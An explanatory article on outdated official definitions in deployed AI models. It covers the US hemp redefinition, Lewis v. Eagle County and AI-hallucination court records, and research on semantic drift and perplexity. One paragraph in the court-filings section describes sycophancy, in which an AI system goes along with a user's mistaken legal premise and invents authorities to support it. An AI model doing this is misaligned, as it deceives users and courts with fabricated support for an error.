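# Outdated official definitions in deployed AI models

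## How an official meaning changes and why a trained model keeps the old one

An official definition is the meaning that a law, standard, guideline or list gives a term, binding or authoritative from a stated date. Tax codes define income, psychiatric manuals define disorders, and sanctions authorities list by name those whom banks may not pay. People increasingly ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, questions whose answers depend on these definitions. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) cites a Thomson Reuters survey in which the use of these tools in legal practice rose from 14 percent in 2024 to 26 percent in 2025. Companies keep a model in service for months or years after its training ends. Official definitions change during that time, so some of the model's answers are no longer correct.

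### The ways a definition changes

The simplest change is an amendment, in which a legislature rewrites only part of a rule. Before January 1, 2025, a German tenant who objected to the termination of a lease on grounds of hardship had to do so in writing, which in German law means with a handwritten signature. Since then, as Prior and colleagues explain, section 574b of the Civil Code has required only "text form", which includes email.

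A legislature can also replace a whole code. China's Civil Code of 2021 consolidated and revised several earlier statutes, including the Contract Law and the Property Law. To compare old law with new, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law*, had to match each of the code's 1,260 articles with its predecessor, if it had one.

Renaming changes a label, but what it refers to may stay much the same. In 2023, for example, liver specialists changed the name of non-alcoholic fatty liver disease to metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease. Renumbering causes a similar but smaller problem. An amendment to the U.S. Code on hemp moves the definition of "Indian tribe" from paragraph 2 of its section to paragraph 4 without changing its wording. Once the move takes effect, an old citation to paragraph 2 will lead to the definition of industrial hemp.

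Sometimes only a threshold changes. US law defines hemp as cannabis with very little THC, the plant's main intoxicating compound, and one bill before Congress would raise the permitted concentration from 0.3 to 1 percent. When a definition relies on a list, an authority can change its meaning by adding or removing an entry. For example, if the authority adds a person to a list, a bank's duty not to deal with listed persons extends to that person, though the wording of the duty stays the same.

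All these changes have a date, which separates them from semantic drift, the gradual change in how people use a word.

### Adoption, effect and the date of the facts

After a legislature adopts a rule, the rule takes effect on its in-force date, often months later, so that people have time to prepare. The date of the facts is when the events in a particular case happened, such as when a tenant sent an email or the parties signed a contract.

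Courts generally apply the law that was in force when the relevant events happened, a principle called non-retroactivity. Huang and colleagues give the example of a 2016 guarantee that comes before a Chinese court in 2023. The Civil Code took effect in between, but the older law may well still apply. Exceptions include cases where the newer rule fills a gap in the older one or better protects the parties' rights. A lawyer therefore has to work out which version governs the facts in question, and it may not be the newest.

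Judging a past case by the current text of a law can give the wrong answer, as a German example from Prior and colleagues shows. In March 2017, a police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol and orders a blood sample without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful at the time. Since August 24, 2017, the police have been able to order such samples themselves for certain traffic offences, so the same order would have been lawful that autumn.

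Outside the courts, the newest version applies more often. A doctor treating a patient needs the current guideline, and a bank about to release a payment needs today's sanctions list. But an auditor reviewing a payment from last year needs the list that was in force at the time.

### A worked example: hemp in the United States

Hemp and marijuana are the same species, *Cannabis sativa*, and federal law distinguishes them by chemistry. In 2018 Congress defined hemp as the plant, and anything derived from it, with no more than 0.3 percent delta-9 THC by dry weight. The definition set no limit on lesser-known forms of THC, such as delta-8, or on THCA, an acid that can turn into THC when heated. Some people concluded that a product could be intoxicating and still count as hemp, a reading known as the "farm bill loophole", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Statutory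 Definition of Hemp and Implications for Agricultural Policy* (2026).

On November 12, 2025 Congress adopted a new definition as part of the law that ended a government shutdown. The figure of 0.3 percent stays, but it now refers to total THC, with THCA included. The new text in the U.S. Code also excludes

- finished products with more than 0.4 milligrams of THC and similar compounds per container;
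- products with cannabinoids (the family of compounds to which THC belongs) that the plant cannot produce;
- products with cannabinoids that the plant can produce but that someone made outside it.

Cannabis that falls outside the definition of hemp counts as marijuana under the Controlled Substances Act, because that act exempts hemp as the farm law defines it. Changing the farm law's definition therefore changes what the drug law covers, although Congress left the drug law's wording alone.

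The new definition was to take effect on November 12, 2026, 365 days after enactment, but Congress postponed most of the change. The postponement is a single sentence, section 2019 of a stopgap spending act that began as a bill on trade with Africa, H.R. 6500. Until December 11, 2026, the new definition applies only to products with cannabinoids that the plant cannot naturally produce, according to the text in the Congressional Record (2026). The president signed the act on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

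That narrow part took effect on schedule, as Angell (2026) reported on November 12 in *First Phase Of Renewed Federal Hemp Product Ban Takes Effect*. As of December 3, the rest was still due to take effect on December 11, according to Reed (2026) in *THC ban takes effect in days*. On December 4, Angell (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senators Revise Hemp Bill With New Regulations* that two senators had rewritten a bill so that it would cancel the ban and regulate the products instead. So in the first days of December 2026, the governing definition was mostly the one from 2018, with one part of the 2025 text added.

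Consider a package with one gummy that weighs 4 grams dry and contains 5 milligrams of delta-9 THC from the plant. The THC makes up 0.125 percent of the weight, so the gummy passes the 2018 test easily. It also contains 12.5 times what the new definition allows per container. Its status, and that of two other products, runs as follows:

| Product | Before November 12, 2026 | November 12 to December 10 | From December 11, unless Congress acts |
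|---|---|---|---|
| The 5-milligram gummy | Hemp | Hemp | Marijuana |
| Cannabis flower with 0.2% delta-9 THC and 15% THCA | Hemp, on the industry's reading | Hemp, on the industry's reading | Marijuana |
| Vape liquid with a cannabinoid the plant cannot produce | Disputed | Marijuana | Marijuana |

The industry's reading of the middle row comes from Rod Kight, a lawyer for cannabis businesses, in Cannabis Law Report's *Most of the federal hemp ban delayed until December 11*. States also have their own definitions of hemp. Wisconsin's keeps the delta-9 test, so the same jar can be hemp under state law and marijuana under federal law.

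### What a model would probably answer

Suppose someone asks a model on December 5, 2026 whether the gummy is hemp under federal law, and the model cannot look anything up.

If the model's training text ends in mid-2025, before adoption, it will most likely give the 2018 definition as current law and answer yes. That answer is correct, but only by luck, and it will be wrong six days later unless Congress acts. For the vape liquid, an answer based on the 2018 definition alone has been wrong since November 12.

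Training text that runs to the spring of 2026 covers the adoption and the original in-force date, but not the postponement. Congress debated a delay after the adoption, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but passed none until September, so November 12 remained the legal date until then. A May briefing from the Wisconsin Legislature (2026) gave November 12 as the date for the whole change, which was correct at the time. A model trained on such text would probably answer that the gummy stopped being hemp on November 12, a month too early. It could also treat the new definition as law from the day of its adoption. A model also has no clock, so unless the prompt includes the date, it may answer as if the present were near the end of its training text.

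The training data for a model trained in 2027 would include text about both definitions, the postponement and whatever Congress does next. The model could still give the 2018 definition because so much more of the text contains it. It could also wrongly give the newest definition to someone who needs the 2018 one, such as a person facing a charge over a sale in October 2026.

No model could have learned all of the new meaning, whatever its training cutoff. The definition refers to compounds with effects similar to THC, and the Food and Drug Administration had 90 days, until February 10, 2026, to publish lists of them. The Congressional Research Service noted that it had not done so by September 28.

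### Why the old text stays

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine which word it outputs next, to fit an enormous body of text. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state from its weights without looking anything up. The training text contains little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so a later amendment to an official definition does not change them.

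A model may also give the old definition when the change came before its cutoff and the new definition was in its training text, probably because much more of that text uses the old one. The 2018 definition of hemp had almost seven years to spread through statutes, laboratory certificates, shop pages and forum answers before Congress replaced it. A model with a cutoff in June 2026 would have about seven months of writing on the replacement. Few people correct old pages, and commentary, textbooks and court rulings on a new rule take years to appear. Much of the writing about a new definition also repeats the old one for comparison. Prior and colleagues cite work on medical questions in which Vladika and colleagues traced outdated answers to training text saturated with older literature.

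A sentence such as "hemp may contain up to 0.3 percent delta-9 THC" was true when it was written, but it has no expiry date. The core of the new definition repeats the old one almost word for word, including the 0.3 percent limit, and differs mainly in which forms of THC count toward it. A model that has learned both definitions can easily blend them.

Even official text can be out of date. A copy of the hemp section in the U.S. Code with a Government Publishing Office signature of November 24, 2026 prints the 2018 definition first, then the replacement and the 365-day rule for when it takes effect. It doesn't mention the postponement, which was almost three months old by then. A reader who relied on that page would conclude that the whole new definition had been in force for twelve days.

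### Staleness, recency bias and fabrication

Staleness is using a superseded definition when the new one applies, such as telling the German tenant in February 2025 that an email is not enough. Recency bias is the opposite error, using the newer definition when the older one applies, as with the blood sample of March 2017. Applying the 0.4-milligram limit to a gummy sold in November 2026 would also be recency bias, since that limit had been enacted but was not yet in force.

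Unlike an outdated definition, a fabricated one was never official. Examples are a hemp limit of 0.7 percent and a section number that no code contains. Searching for the cited provision will usually expose a fabrication, because nothing turns up. The same search won't expose an outdated definition, because the provision exists or once did, and the wording may match an official page exactly. To catch it, the checker has to compare the dates when that version was in force with the date of the facts.

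### Where a system holds a definition

A deployed system can hold a definition in its weights, its prompt, a searchable document store or ordinary program code. To update the weights, developers use further training or knowledge editing, which changes a chosen piece of knowledge without full retraining. To update the prompt, the text that the model receives with each question, they write in the new definition and keep it there for every later question. To update a document store, they add the new version with its in-force date and keep the old one, so that a search with a date filter can retrieve the version in force on the relevant day. To update program code, they rewrite the rule, test it and release the result.

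One product may hold a definition in several places at once, and correcting it in one leaves the others unchanged. A compliance tool for hemp sellers might retrieve the new statute from its document store and quote it correctly, while its code still compares delta-9 THC with 0.3 percent. A developer who searched that code for an outdated number would not find one, because the new statute keeps the 0.3 percent figure.

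## Outdated law in court filings and public advice

In a lawsuit, the other side has good reason to check the law a filing relies on, and a judge who learns of a mistake may describe it in a public ruling. Such rulings are therefore one of the few records of how AI systems' legal answers fare outside tests. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects them from around the world in an online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*.

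### What the database counts

Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found, or implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated content, typically a citation to a case that never existed. An accusation alone usually isn't enough, but Charlotin does include some decisions in which one side alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it. One entry concerns a former solicitor in Britain who cited at least 27 cases that the regulator could not find. Charlotin notes that the solicitor denied using AI and said the cases came from Google searches.

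The database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Many entries record only a warning. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 US entries that involve a lawyer.

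Charlotin also sorts the errors by type, including "Outdated Advice", which has subcategories for repealed law and overturned cases. Summaries of the database tend to pass over this type. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) puts fabricated citations first and lists misrepresented precedents and false quotations among the other frequent types, but doesn't mention outdated law. Vaquill gives no figure for it.

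Charlotin's database lists 50 decisions for November 4 to 17, 2025, which give a rough idea of the share. Their tags are below, and one decision can have several.

| Type of error | Decisions | Share of the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 39 | 78% |
| Misrepresented | 21 | 42% |
| False quotes | 15 | 30% |
| Outdated advice | 2 | 4% |

Two decisions are too few for a reliable estimate. Even if these two weeks were a random sample of the database, the true share could be from under 1 percent to about 14 percent. None of the 23 decisions in an older stretch from May 2025 has the tag.

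Both outdated entries concern repealed law, but both also contain other errors, so neither shows a court reacting to outdated law alone. In one, from an administrative tribunal in Quebec, a person without a lawyer also misquoted and misrepresented legal provisions. In the other, *Lewis v. Eagle County*, a lawyer also cited four cases that do not exist.

The database usually can't show which AI system was at fault, or even that there was one. Charlotin lists the tool as "Implied" for 38 of the 50 decisions, meaning that the use of AI is an inference. Another eight are listed as "Unidentified", and only four name a product (ChatGPT in three cases and Google's AI Overview in one). Larger counts also found no named tool in most cases. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* found a named tool in 34 of 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. A year later, Vaquill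 found a named tool in 117 of 587 cases.

The entries rarely name the model used, let alone its training cutoff or whether it could search the web. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether an outdated rule came from old training text. The details matter less for invented cases, which are wrong whichever model produced them.

### Lewis v. Eagle County

The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's ruling in *Lewis v. Eagle County Government* (2025) gives the fullest account of an outdated rule in these entries. In July 2025 Matthew Lewis sued the county for unpaid overtime on behalf of a group of airport workers whose jobs combined aircraft rescue and firefighting with airport operations and maintenance. The county treated them as firefighters, who are partially exempt from overtime pay under federal law.

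Lewis argued in the complaint that the exemption did not apply because the workers spent most of their time on other duties. The complaint relied on a federal regulation, 29 C.F.R. § 553.212, and what lawyers call the "20% rule". Under that rule, someone who spent more than 20 percent of their working time on anything other than firefighting did not count as an employee engaged in fire protection.

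For firefighters, the rule had been gone for fourteen years. Congress had written a new definition in 1999. It covers employees who

- have training in fire suppression, and the legal authority and responsibility to do it;
- work for the fire department of a municipality, county, fire district or state;
- engage in preventing, controlling and extinguishing fires, or respond to emergencies that endanger life, property or the environment.

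The definition sets no limit on other work, as CTAS's *Fire Protection Activities*, a guide for county officials in Tennessee, points out.

The Department of Labor did not remove the 20% rule for firefighters from its regulations until 2011, so for more than eleven years anyone who copied the official regulation on this point was copying a test that the statute no longer contained. The removal was part of a general revision of regulations that had "become out of date because of subsequent legislation" (Department of Labor, *Updating Regulations Issued Under the Fair Labor Standards Act*, 2011). In January 2017 the department was still replacing the word "firefighter" with the statutory term in two other sections (Federal Register, *Updating Regulations Issued Under the Fair Labor Standards Act, Service Contract Act*, 2017).

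The change made the exemption apply to some workers it hadn't covered before. Suppose someone spends 30 percent of their time on firefighting duties and 70 percent on runway maintenance. Under the old rule, 70 percent is far above the limit, so the exemption doesn't apply and the county owes ordinary overtime. Under the current definition, the split doesn't matter, and the exemption applies if the worker meets all of the criteria. The case ended before the court decided whether the Eagle County workers met them.

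The county's lawyer noticed the error. In late August 2025 the two sides discussed what the county might raise in a motion to dismiss, and by September 9 Lewis's lawyer had filed a new complaint that no longer mentioned the regulation. It still argued that the workers seldom fought fires, and it cited six court decisions in support.

Four of those six cases did not exist as cited. Of the two real ones, *Huff v. DeKalb County* contradicted the argument, because the court had held that an employee could fall under the exemption without actually fighting fires. The other, *Morrison v. County of Fairfax*, did not concern the 1999 definition. When the county's lawyer asked for copies of the four missing cases, Lewis's lawyer replied that they existed but did not belong in the complaint.

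A third version of the complaint replaced all six with two real decisions, neither of which supported the point either. The accompanying motion listed what Lewis's lawyer called the correct versions of the four missing citations. One of them replaced an invented citation with another piece of old law, *Lang v. City of Omaha*, a real 1999 ruling that the lawyer's own note described as a "pre-amendment case".

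On October 7 the county objected, citing the outdated regulation as its first ground. Lewis withdrew the lawsuit two days later. The judge, Nina Wang, still ordered Lewis's lawyer to explain why the court should not impose sanctions for misuse of generative AI. At a hearing on November 3 the lawyer conceded that the original complaint had relied on a superseded regulation.

The court ruled on November 14 that all three versions had violated Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry and to base their claims on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The 20% rule was the only specific legal error the court described in the first version, so relying on a superseded rule can apparently breach Rule 11 even if the filing cites no invented cases. The lawyer and the law firm had to pay $3,000 between them, plus the county's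 reasonable attorney's fees. According to Charlotin, a later order set the fees at $25,000. Lewis kept the right to sue again because nothing suggested that he knew what his lawyer was doing.

The *Lewis* ruling doesn't establish that an AI system supplied the outdated rule. The lawyer repeatedly denied using AI, and blamed disorganised notes and placeholder citations. The court wrote that the faulty citations had the hallmarks of generative AI, such as a slightly wrong party name and repeated errors in courts and years, but all the hallmarks it listed concern case citations in the later complaint. The 20% rule could just as easily have come from an old brief or textbook, since lawyers cited superseded rules long before chatbots existed.

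### Why the record misses outdated law

In *Lewis*, the two sides dealt with the outdated rule in about two weeks, without the judge. The rule got into Charlotin's database because the same lawyer's second complaint cited cases that nobody could find. If that complaint had cited real and relevant cases, there would probably have been no hearing on AI and no ruling for Charlotin to list.

A search for each citation in *Lewis* would have exposed only those in the last row:

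| Citation | Exists? | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| 29 C.F.R. § 553.212 | Yes | Its 20 percent limit no longer covers firefighters |
| *Lang v. City of Omaha* (8th Circuit, 1999) | Yes | Older than the current definition |
| *Huff v. DeKalb County* | Yes | Contradicts the argument |
| *Morrison v. County of Fairfax* | Yes | Does not concern the 1999 definition |
| "Christian v. Harris County" and three others | No | Nobody could find them as cited |

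The error about the regulation is particularly hard to catch. Section 553.212 is still in force and still contains a 20 percent limit, but the limit now applies to law enforcement employees. A hurried reader who looked up the section might see the familiar percentage and not notice that the text no longer mentions firefighters.

Even when someone catches outdated law in a filing, it is less likely than an invented case to enter Charlotin's database, which requires a link to AI. Invented cases are hard to explain without AI. In an Israeli case from May 2025, according to Charlotin, the judge could not see how else a fictitious judgment could get into a filing. A repealed provision could easily come from an old template or a lawyer who missed an amendment. A judge who finds one can apply the current law and reject the argument without mentioning AI, in which case the ruling would not qualify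 for the database even if a chatbot had written the whole filing.

Tests built from court rulings can have the same gap. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) took its list of error types from rulings about hallucinated citations, then planted such errors in excerpts from legal briefs to see whether AI could detect them. This is a sensible way to study the errors that courts complain about, but it will give little weight to outdated law if courts rarely connect that problem with AI.

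Some of the fabrications may also stem from outdated law. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes sycophancy, in which an AI system goes along with a user's mistaken premise. When asked to support an incorrect legal proposition, the system often produces plausible arguments from invented or misdescribed authorities. A user might wrongly assume that a repealed rule is still in force and ask for recent decisions applying it. Such decisions are scarce, so the system may invent some, and the database would then record the error as a fabrication. The sequence of events in *Lewis* would fit this explanation, but nobody has shown that this is what happened.

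The count may also include false positives, because an entry tagged as outdated advice may be a human mistake. That is a real possibility in *Lewis*, one of only two such entries in the fortnight. The undercount is probably the larger problem, though nobody knows by how much, because an outdated rule can drop out at many points before it reaches the database. Vaquill points out that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged, so the database can't be used to calculate any error rate. Measuring rates requires controlled tests, such as the one Prior and colleagues ran on amended German statutes.

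Lawyers can check for outdated law with a citator, an index that shows what later courts and legislatures did to a case or statute, including whether they overruled or repealed it. According to LLRX, the real advantage of specialised legal products over general chatbots is access to curated legal databases with citators. That access is only a partial safeguard. Social Science Space cites a study in which AI tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which both have such databases, hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time.

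### Advice to people without a lawyer

By Vaquill's count, 885 of the 1,492 US entries in the database involve people without a lawyer. Pfefferkorn sees them as people who cannot afford representation and turn to free or cheap AI tools. They are also less likely to have a citator. When someone acts on outdated advice without going to court, such as by sending the wrong notice or giving up a valid claim, there may be no opposing lawyer to point out the mistake and no ruling to record it.

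In an early test, law lecturers at the Open University in Britain put everyday legal questions to the chatbots of the time. Some of the answers on divorce described the law of England and Wales as it stood before April 6, 2022. Until then, a spouse who wanted a divorce had to prove that the marriage had broken down by showing one of five facts, such as adultery, unreasonable behaviour or at least two years of separation. Now a statement that the marriage has broken down is enough. Someone who followed the old answer might have needlessly accused their spouse of misconduct or waited two years before applying.

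The superseded rule is easy to recognise here because the old requirement matches a law with a known end date. The models behind ChatGPT in early 2023 probably gave the old rule because their training text ended in September 2021. Parliament had passed the reform in June 2020, so that text could include descriptions of the new law, but the old law was still in force and nearly everything written about divorce was based on it. Those models are long out of date, so the test is weak evidence of how often current chatbots make this mistake, particularly those that search the web.

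New York City's chatbot for business owners is a less clear case of outdated law. The city launched it in October 2023, and in March 2024 reporters at The Markup, a news outlet, found that it was telling businesses to break the law. For example, it said that a shop could refuse cash. That had been legal until a city ban took effect in November 2020, so an outdated rule might explain the answer. But the chatbot also told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, an error that no recent change in the law explains, and told landlords that they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, which the city had banned in 2008. Whatever caused those errors could also have caused the cash error. The reporters showed that the chatbot gave bad advice, but they could not see where its answers came from, so the case is only weak evidence that it relied on outdated law.

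The city kept the chatbot online after the report. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans to shut it down.

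## Words that drift and definitions that change on a date

The judges and the reporters in New York could not see what text an AI system had learned from, but researchers who study language change can, because they choose the training text and sort it by date. Most of their experiments concern semantic drift and the gradual ageing of models that comes with it. The measures used in these experiments may not detect when an official definition has gone out of date.

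### Measuring drift in a word

A language model represents each use of a word as a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. To find out whether a word has drifted, a researcher collects sentences that contain it from two periods, computes a vector for each use, averages the vectors within each period and compares the two averages. The usual comparison is cosine distance:

distance(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

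The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths. The distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose the average vector for "mask" is (4, 3) in posts from 2019 and (0, 5) in posts from 2020, where the first number reflects nearby words about skin care and the second nearby words about disease. The top of the fraction is 4 × 0 + 3 × 5 = 15, and both vectors have length 5, so the distance is 1 − 15/25 = 0.4. If the 2020 vector were (8, 6), the distance would be 0, because the distance depends only on the vectors' directions.

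A word's average vector can hide a change in meaning. *Swap and Predict* (Aida and Bollegala, 2023) gives the example of "cell", which came to mean a phone while keeping its older senses in prisons and biology. The paper's method also records how widely the vectors spread, and it checks each result by swapping random sentences between the two periods being compared. The swap makes little difference if the word has kept its meaning, but if the meaning has changed, it mixes the senses and brings the periods closer together. The method repeats the swap twenty times because a single estimate is unreliable, especially for rare words, which include many legal terms.

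People can also judge drift directly. *TempoWiC* (Loureiro, 2022) contains pairs of tweets that share a word but were posted a year apart, and the task is to say whether the word means the same in both. In one pair, "mask" is a cosmetic product in August 2019 and something worn at work in August 2020. The dataset has 3,297 pairs for 34 words, all of which had suddenly become popular on Twitter. Three annotators judged each pair and the majority answer was used, but they often disagreed, particularly about "mask" and "virus".

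The best system in the original tests relied on the cosine similarity between the word's vectors in the two tweets. It scored 70.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, compared with 50 for random guessing. Macro-F1 gives "same" and "different" equal weight, so always choosing the more common answer scores poorly. The system's underlying model was trained only on text from before 2020, when the first of the words became popular. The surrounding words were often sufficient to tell two senses apart, even when one was new.

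### Prediction error on later text

Another measure covers whole documents. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and perplexity summarises how badly it predicted the words that actually came:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(word))

A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely words. If perplexity rises on text written after training, the language or the world has changed from what the model learned.

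In the standard experiment, from *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues trained one model on text up to September 2017 and a control model on an equal amount that included text from 2018 and 2019. They then tested both on other documents from those two years. The model trained on older text had 6 percent higher perplexity on one collection of news, 8 percent on scientific abstracts and 16 percent on a larger news collection. The gap widened month by month, fastest for names and numbers.

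Making the model 60 percent larger lowered perplexity overall but had no significant effect on how fast perplexity rose with time. By late 2019, the smaller model with recent training text was outperforming the larger one without it. These models had at most 448 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (Nylund, Gururangan and Smith, 2023) found the same roughly steady yearly decline in performance in models of up to 3 billion parameters. Those are still small, but there is reason to expect the result to hold for larger models, because extra parameters can't supply facts from after the training cutoff.

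Whether a model's performance declines over time depends on the task. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, studied four tasks in which the correct answer doesn't depend on the date, such as deciding whether a product review is negative. Pre-trained models did not necessarily get worse on these tasks over time, although retraining on recent text still helped. Questions about official definitions differ because their correct answers do depend on the date.

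Lazaridou and colleagues also ran such a test, asking who held particular government posts in 2019. Accuracy fell substantially as the gap between the end of the training text and 2019 grew. But when they supplied a news article containing the answer, a model with training text up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well on questions from 2009 as one with text up to the end of 2009. The basic case for retrieval is that an old model can use a new text if someone puts it in the prompt.

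### Training by period

More recent work builds dates into the model. For *TiMoE* (2025), Faro, Fan and colleagues trained six small models, called experts, each on web text from a different two-year period between 2013 and 2024. When a question comes with a date, the system leaves out experts trained on later text and combines the predictions of the rest. On about 10,000 questions whose answers change over time, this cut errors from using later knowledge by up to 15 percent. On general tasks, however, the combined experts scored 5.6 percent below a single model trained on all the text.

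For law, two-year periods are too coarse. The German rule on blood samples changed in August 2017, partway through one period, so the system would use the same experts for questions about March and September of that year. Each page is also dated by when a crawler collected it, so a shop's old page about hemp, collected in 2024, would count as text from 2024. Faro and colleagues acknowledge that each period contains older material.

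*Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025) describes a method that trains a model on each period, projects future weights from how the weights change between periods, and averages the models according to how close they are to that projection. It beat earlier methods on seven benchmarks. Projection works when a trend continues, but nothing in how people wrote about hemp between 2018 and 2025 pointed to a limit of 0.4 milligrams per container.

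### Legal text from later years

Legal classifiers, which sort documents by topic or by the provisions involved, also do worse when their training text is older. Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024), in *ChronosLex*, put the training documents in order of date, split them into halves of equal size and trained one classifier on each. Both then had to label the same later documents. The macro-F1 scores were:

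| Documents and labels | Older half | Newer half |
|---|---|---|
| UK legislation, 18 topics | 72.9 | 73.3 |
| UK legislation, 69 topics | 50.5 | 52.4 |
| EU legislation, 21 topics | 59.2 | 64.1 |
| EU legislation, 127 topics | 38.4 | 43.7 |
| European human rights cases, articles violated | 47.7 | 52.3 |
| European human rights cases, articles allegedly violated | 43.8 | 49.1 |

The newer half did better in every comparison. The UK differences are small compared with the standard deviations, but the EU differences are much larger than theirs. The newer half's vocabulary was also closer to that of the test documents, though Santosh and colleagues point out that counting words misses changes in their meaning.

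They then trained on the full set one period at a time, in chronological order, which helped on three of the six datasets. On the other three, the classifier overfitted to recent documents, a problem related to recency bias. Methods that protect or revisit what the model learned earlier mostly fixed this.

*LexTempus* (2025), a later system from the same group, by Santosh and Vuong, includes something close to a drift alarm. It keeps the weights of GPT-2, a small, older language model, fixed while small add-on modules learn from court judgments in order of date. When perplexity on a new judgment jumps well above its recent average, the system adds another module. Average perplexity on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights was 2.46, compared with 3.22 for ordinary continued training. On EU judgments, it was 4.65, compared with 5.28.

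Using the alarm to decide when to add modules made little difference. In a simpler version of the system, adding them when perplexity jumped gave 2.48 and 4.67, while adding them at fixed intervals gave 2.50 and 4.69. Low perplexity also doesn't guarantee that a model reflects current law. The method with the lowest perplexity in the comparison kept retraining on a sample of past judgments, and Santosh and Vuong found in a case study that it could reinforce precedents that later rulings had superseded.

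Prior and colleagues call ChronosLex and LexTempus "reactive" because both adapt only after a new statute or interpretation appears in the training text.

### When the statute changes and the language does not

Two other projects change the law but not the language of the case. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests models that predict the outcome of a case from its facts. It breaks a legal provision into six parts, including who acts, what they do, under what conditions and with what sentence. It then defines 31 kinds of revision to those parts, such as widening the scope of an offence or changing the length of the sentence.

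A newly revised law has few judgments to check predictions against, so Han and colleagues tested whether models' predictions change as logic requires. If a revision removes a certain kind of object from an offence, a defendant who took such an object should no longer be guilty of it, while predictions for other defendants should stay the same. The five models they tested were reliable when the outcome should stay the same but struggled when it should change. The large language models adapted better than the others only to changes in sentencing. All five did worse when the test expressed a change indirectly, which suggests that they were partly matching keywords.

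The good results are less reassuring than they look, because a model that ignores the revision will pass every test where the revision shouldn't change the answer. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a benchmark for Taiwanese law, describes the failures in *LawShift* as models returning to outdated legal concepts from their training data.

The newest evidence comes from real amendments. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 51 percent cite law that has since changed. In one case from 2014, a woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused because the provision did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model awarded the sister the money when given the current text, but agreed with the court when given the text from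 the time of the case.

They repeated this comparison with 13 models on 1,670 questions, graded from 0 to 10 by the method Thai bar examiners use. Where an amendment had changed the rule, the models scored 0.45 points lower on average when they read the current text, but their scores didn't drop where it had changed only the wording. The average loss is modest, perhaps because many amendments don't affect the point in dispute. Checking which sections a model cited did not reveal the loss, because an amended section usually keeps its number.

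A drift measure tracks only wording and usage, and the amount of new wording is a poor guide to whether an old answer is now wrong.

### A decreed change on its first day

Unless Congress acts, most of the new hemp definition takes effect on December 11, 2026. Shop pages, laboratory certificates and forum answers will read much as they did the day before. Suppose that in the following month 2 percent of uses of "hemp" follow the new definition. To give the drift measure its best chance, suppose too that the two senses are as far apart as the two averages for "mask" above, (4, 3) and (0, 5). The distance between the old average and the new month's average then depends on the share of new uses:

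| Share of uses with the new sense | Cosine distance |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.003 |
| 50% | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0.40 |

At small shares the distance grows roughly with the square of the share, so the measure is least sensitive when a warning would be most useful. The assumption about the two senses is also generous, because people write about hemp gummies in nearly the same words whichever form of THC counts toward the limit. Even the last row could therefore be close to zero. The TempoWiC question has the same weakness. If one post from December 10 and another from December 11 both call a gummy "legal hemp", annotators would say the word means the same in both, but only the first post would be right.

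Perplexity is also a poor way to detect a changed definition. If only the permitted THC level is new in a news article of 551 words, the average length in one of Lazaridou's collections, and the model assigns the new figure a thousandth of the probability it assigns the old one, the article's perplexity rises by a factor of 1000^(1/551), or about 1.3 percent. Ordinary ageing raised perplexity by 6 to 16 percent in two years. In an average over thousands of articles, most of which don't mention hemp, the effect of the new figure would be too small to notice.

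An alarm based on court judgments, as in LexTempus, would probably go off even later. Cases take time to reach a court, so many of the first judgments after a change still apply the old rule to earlier events. Official text can lag too. A drift monitor that checked only the Department of Labor's firefighter regulation would have missed the new definition for over eleven years.

Drift monitors can also raise an alarm when no definition has changed. In TiMoE's experts, "coronavirus" was closest to "lockdown" in 2019–2020 and then moved away, because people discussed the two together less often. A controversial bill can also change which words people use together, whether or not it passes. Drift could hint at a well-publicised change early, since news about the hemp ban began long before the ban took effect. But it wouldn't reveal the new definition or its date, and few amendments get that much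 attention.

Drift monitoring is more useful for unannounced changes, such as courts slowly broadening what counts as privacy. It can detect a new name once writers adopt it, as with the new term for fatty liver disease, and show which subjects a model is becoming outdated on. It helps little when a committee redefines a diagnosis and patients' records stay the same, because the classifier's input still looks normal even though its labels are out of date.

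When an official body changes a definition, the publication of the change is an earlier signal than its use in other text. The law that redefined hemp gave the new wording and the date it would take effect a year in advance. Britain's Parliament passed the divorce reform almost two years before it took effect. Even a rule that takes effect on the day of publication appears in the official journal before much other text uses it.

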